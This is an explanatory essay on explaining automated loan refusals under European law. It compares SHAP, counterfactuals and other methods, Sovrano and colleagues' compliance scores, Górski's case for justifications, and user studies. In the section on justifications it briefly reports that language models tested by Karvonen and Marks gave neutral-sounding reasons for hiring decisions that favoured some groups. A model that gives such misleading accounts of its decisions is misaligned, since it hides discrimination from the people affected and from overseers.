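The study collected four to nine opinions per method, so it can identify objections but not show how common they are among lawyers. State and colleagues also acknowledge asking some leading questions. The experts judged charts, whereas a lender might send a short written list, so some of their criticism concerns the format and not the attributions. The experts could not say that any of the four explanations complied with the GDPR.

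### A compliance score that puts SHAP first

Sovrano and colleagues view SHAP much more favourably, but they did not ask anyone to read an explanation. They rated ten post-hoc methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and calculated how well each method matched the AI Act's requirements. SHAP scored highest for Article 86, at 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which looks for short if-then rules, came second with 0.68.

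In their reading, Article 86 calls for five of the seven properties, which they sort into three groups:

- Faithfulness: the explanation has no false positives (features that did not influence the result) and no false negatives (influential features that it leaves out).
- Robustness: similar cases receive similar explanations, and adversarial inputs cannot easily distort them.
- Complexity: the explanation names only a few features.

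They do not think Article 86 requires an explanation to cover the model's whole rationale or to be very detailed, but the method must be able to explain a single decision after the fact.

Each property s has a legal weight λ, which is 1 if the article requires the property and 0.5 if it requires it only in part. Here, only resistance to adversarial inputs has a weight of 0.5. The score for a group is the weighted average

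w = Σ λₛ × (markₛ / 5) / Σ λₛ

and the final score is the plain average of the three groups. For SHAP, the calculation is

Faithfulness: (1 × 5/5 + 1 × 5/5) / 2 = 1.00

Robustness: (1 × 4/5 + 0.5 × 4/5) / 1.5 = 0.80

Complexity: 3/5 = 0.60

Final score: (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80

The next table shows the marks of four methods and the scores that result from the formula.

| Property | SHAP | Anchors | DiCE | LIME |
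|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false positives | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| No false negatives | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stability | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Few features | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Score for Article 86 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

ChatGPT 4o produced the first estimates of the marks, and Sovrano and colleagues changed every one after comparing them with the research literature. The final marks are therefore the judgement of three researchers and are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods. Sovrano and colleagues warn that the marks do not prove legal compliance, and they want legal and technical experts to test them in real cases.

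They also changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. But they did not vary the marks, which matter more. If SHAP received 3 instead of 5 for both false positives and false negatives, its score would fall to 0.67, just below Anchors.

### Do SHAP's marks hold up?

The two top marks are for exact Shapley values, and Sovrano and colleagues note that approximations can be less faithful. But even exact values can fail both tests. In the earlier example, the lender considers guarantors only for new customers. For the existing customer who was refused, having a guarantor received +1/8 although it could not have affected her result, which is a false positive. If her record had been clean, being an existing customer would have received 0 although it was part of the rule that got her accepted, which is a false negative.

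SHAP does better if "influence" means that the model uses the feature for at least some people. Under that meaning, interventional Shapley values produce no false positives, though conditional ones still do. But Article 86 concerns the decision about one person, so the stricter meaning fits it better, and neither version should score a 5.

The 4 for stability is also generous. Sovrano and colleagues gave LIME and Anchors a 1 because both depend on random sampling. The usual SHAP software also draws a random sample of background cases, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that the leading features can differ between runs. A lender can prevent this by fixing the sample, but fixing the random numbers would also make LIME repeatable.

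SHAP's mark of 4 for adversarial robustness is easier to defend under Sovrano and colleagues' definition, which concerns manipulated inputs. The company that computes the attributions is a greater threat to an applicant, because it can design its model or choose its comparison group so that SHAP hides discrimination. Lowering the mark to 1 would reduce SHAP's score by only 0.07, since adversarial robustness has half weight in one of three groups. A regulator worried about dishonest lenders would probably give it more weight.

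These corrections do not show that another method is best, because the other marks would need the same scrutiny. For example, DiCE also has a 4 for adversarial robustness, although companies can manipulate counterfactual searches too.

Another problem is that none of the five properties in the score measures how well a method explains the AI system's role in the decision, which Article 86 entitles people to have explained. Sovrano and colleagues also deliberately excluded how a company presents the information. SHAP could therefore score highest of the ten methods and still leave a customer unable to understand a refusal, as many of the legal experts feared.

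Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues are more cautious in *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024). They derive separate requirements from different fields of European law, and point out that SHAP does not guarantee a correct explanation and that counterfactuals alone may not be enough for the person affected. A lender therefore can't solve the problem just by replacing one with the other.

### Why a refusal needs a justification

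If a lender's letter lists "District −20" and that number is perfectly faithful to the model, the applicant learns that her district lowered her score, but not why the lender is justified in using it. Górski argues that people need a justification as well as a technical explanation, and uses credit scoring as his example.

Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). A judge's intuitions and moods may affect a ruling, but the parties expect the written judgment to set out facts and law, not what went on in the judge's brain. He thinks a list of attributions resembles a report on the judge's brain.

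A justification should state the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connect them in an argument that the customer and a supervisory authority can examine. For the applicant who scored 565, the attribution "missed payments −30" is at most a starting point. The lender would also have to say which payments she missed and when, why missed payments are relevant to whether she can repay this loan, and why it sets the threshold at 580.

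Górski finds support in the European data protection authorities' guidelines, which recommend telling people why the categories of data are pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. Attribution software cannot provide either explanation. He also relies on the wording of the Consumer Credit Directive, which he thinks displaces Article 86 for consumer loans. The directive requires lenders to explain the "significance" and "effects" of automated processing as well as its "logic", so describing the logic can't be enough.

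A lender that buys its scores from a credit bureau would also have to give its own reasons. Górski compares the lender to a court that appoints an expert. The court may nearly always follow the expert's opinion, but its judgment cannot simply say that the expert decided.

His evidence that attributions don't work for non-specialists comes partly from earlier studies with lawyers, including his own. In one, software highlighted the passages of a text that mattered most to a classification, and lawyers were unsure how to interpret the highlights. In another, tax lawyers found the explanations completely unlike the material they normally worked with. These reactions show that attributions are unfamiliar to lawyers, but lawyers might still learn to use them with training, which refused applicants are unlikely to get.

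Two legal experts interviewed in *The explanation dialogues* argued strongly for adding a justification, one because most of these explanations leave out the arguments a person would want to make. Bordt and colleagues describe a broad consensus that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority already demands a justification when a company automates a decision.

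A justification can be persuasive even if it has nothing to do with the real cause of a decision. A lender might cite an applicant's missed payments to justify refusing her a loan when its model actually penalised her for her age. The language models that Karvonen and Marks tested gave neutral reasons for hiring decisions that favoured some groups over others. The Court of Justice also requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", which a justification written afterwards may not provide.

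Górski avoids this objection in principle because he wants the right to cover both kinds of explanation. But his comparison with judges is limited, because nobody can rerun a judge's decision with the defendant's age changed, so the legal system has to rely on written reasons and appeals. A lender can rerun its model in a fraction of a second, which is a good reason to demand more from it than from a judge.

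### What lay people get from attributions

Experiments can measure what an ordinary customer would understand, whereas lawyers can only guess. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people played the lender and decided whether to accept loan applications. They practised on eight cases with feedback and then decided eight more without it. One group had no AI, another saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and four groups also saw an explanation in the form of Shapley values, similar cases, a rule or a counterfactual.

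Shapley values raised the odds of a correct decision by an estimated factor of 1.4 (p = 0.035). Since Cau and Spano were testing several hypotheses, they had set a stricter limit of 0.01, so they could not rule out chance. The estimate for counterfactuals was about 1.5, but its p-value was also above the limit. The experiment was designed to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a small one, so the result doesn't prove that attributions are useless.

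In an exploratory analysis, Cau and Spano examined whether explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong, which matters to an applicant who suspects a mistake. Counterfactuals improved accuracy and made people more likely to follow correct predictions, but other figures suggested that they sometimes confused people when the AI was right. These findings do not fit together well and need to be tested in a new experiment. Cau and Spano report no comparable benefit for Shapley values. They also cite an earlier study on predicting incomes, in which attributions tended to make people follow the AI when it was wrong.

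People found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the Shapley values, even though the counterfactuals seemed to help them at least as much. Perceived clarity is therefore a poor guide to usefulness. Among those who saw Shapley values, eight praised their clarity and ten wanted to know where the weights came from.

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested whether people know what an attribution means. Ninety-four members of the public and 69 medical students read about fictitious patients and an algorithm's predictions of their cancer risk. Some explanations were SHAP charts, and others used a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which resets one feature to a healthy baseline value and reports how much the predicted risk changes.

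Most participants could read the ranking: 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature in at least three of four cases. But when they had to choose the correct meaning of a SHAP percentage from four descriptions, only about 32% of the public's answers and 24% of the students' were correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The wrong answers included "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", and many people would naturally read such a number that way.

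Rago and colleagues admit that the question may have been too hard. The correct description of SHAP was also rather vague. The public did no better with the simpler method, at about 24%, though the students reached about 39%. Still, a customer who can identify the main factor but can't say what its number means has understood about as much as she would have from an American letter that lists the principal reasons without numbers.

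### Turning attributions into prose

Text can make attributions feel clearer. In Rago and colleagues' experiment, members of the public rated their understanding on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 5.6 for the SHAP charts, 5.5 for the Occlusion-1 charts, and 6.6 when the Occlusion-1 results were written as sentences. Among the students, the text had no advantage over the chart of the same results.

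Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP explanations written as sentences because they saw no good way to write them. In one of their examples, a 65-year-old smoker had a predicted risk of 31.9%. The Occlusion-1 text said that her difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.8 points compared with having no such difficulty, so a reader can work out that her risk would be about 1% without that symptom. The six effects in the text add up to 108 points, more than three times the predicted risk, because the features interact and the method changes only one at a time. SHAP values would add up correctly, but no equally simple sentence describes what each one means.

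Language models can now write text that explains attributions. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared SHAP charts alone, charts with a general text, and charts with a text that a language model had adapted to the context. Lay people rated their understanding of the explanation higher with the general text than with charts alone, and highest with the adapted text. Experts gained little from the adapted text because they could already interpret the charts.

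But these participants only rated their own understanding, and the study did not test whether it was correct. Rago and colleagues mention research on intensive care doctors that found no correlation between how well they said they understood explanations and how much the explanations affected their behaviour. Good writing might even give people confidence in a wrong interpretation.

Text written by a language model can also mislead without getting any number wrong. If the model rewrites the guarantor's +1/8 as "Your guarantor counted in your favour", the sentence matches the sign of the attribution but is false for that customer. If it rewrites "income −5" as "A higher income would improve your score", the sentence is a prediction that the attribution doesn't support. Software that checks the text against the SHAP values would accept the first sentence and probably the second.

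Górski thinks language models could draft justifications from the facts of a case and the output of attribution software. He warns that these drafts may seem convincing but contain invented facts, and he is working on adding logical rules that express how a credit system handles common cases. Even with these rules, someone at the lender would have to confirm that the stated reasons were the actual reasons for refusing credit.

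A company can let people choose which questions to ask instead of giving them a finished text. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes a chat assistant for a loan-approval task that uses SHAP to answer which features mattered most. When a user asks what would happen if the applicant's data were different, the assistant runs the model on the changed profile, so the user doesn't have to infer the answer from SHAP values.

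### Can people use attributions to contest a decision?

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. None of the experiments above measured whether people could do this. Their participants judged strangers' loan applications or patients' risks, not decisions about themselves. A real applicant knows her own finances, so she may notice a wrong entry that the participants could not, but she also has a stake in the result and may look for faults where there are none.

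Freiesleben and colleagues describe a loan applicant refused by a decision tree. A counterfactual showed that the tree would have approved the same person for a loan that was larger by just 38. An applicant who learned this could reasonably object that borrowing more should not make someone a safer risk. But Freiesleben and colleagues chose this case because, among all the refused applicants, this one needed the smallest change, so it doesn't show how often counterfactuals expose such flaws.

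Researchers could test this directly by planting an error in each participant's file and refusing them on the basis of that file. Some participants would receive attributions, some counterfactuals, and some only the refusal. The researchers would then count how many in each group found the error and got the decision reversed.
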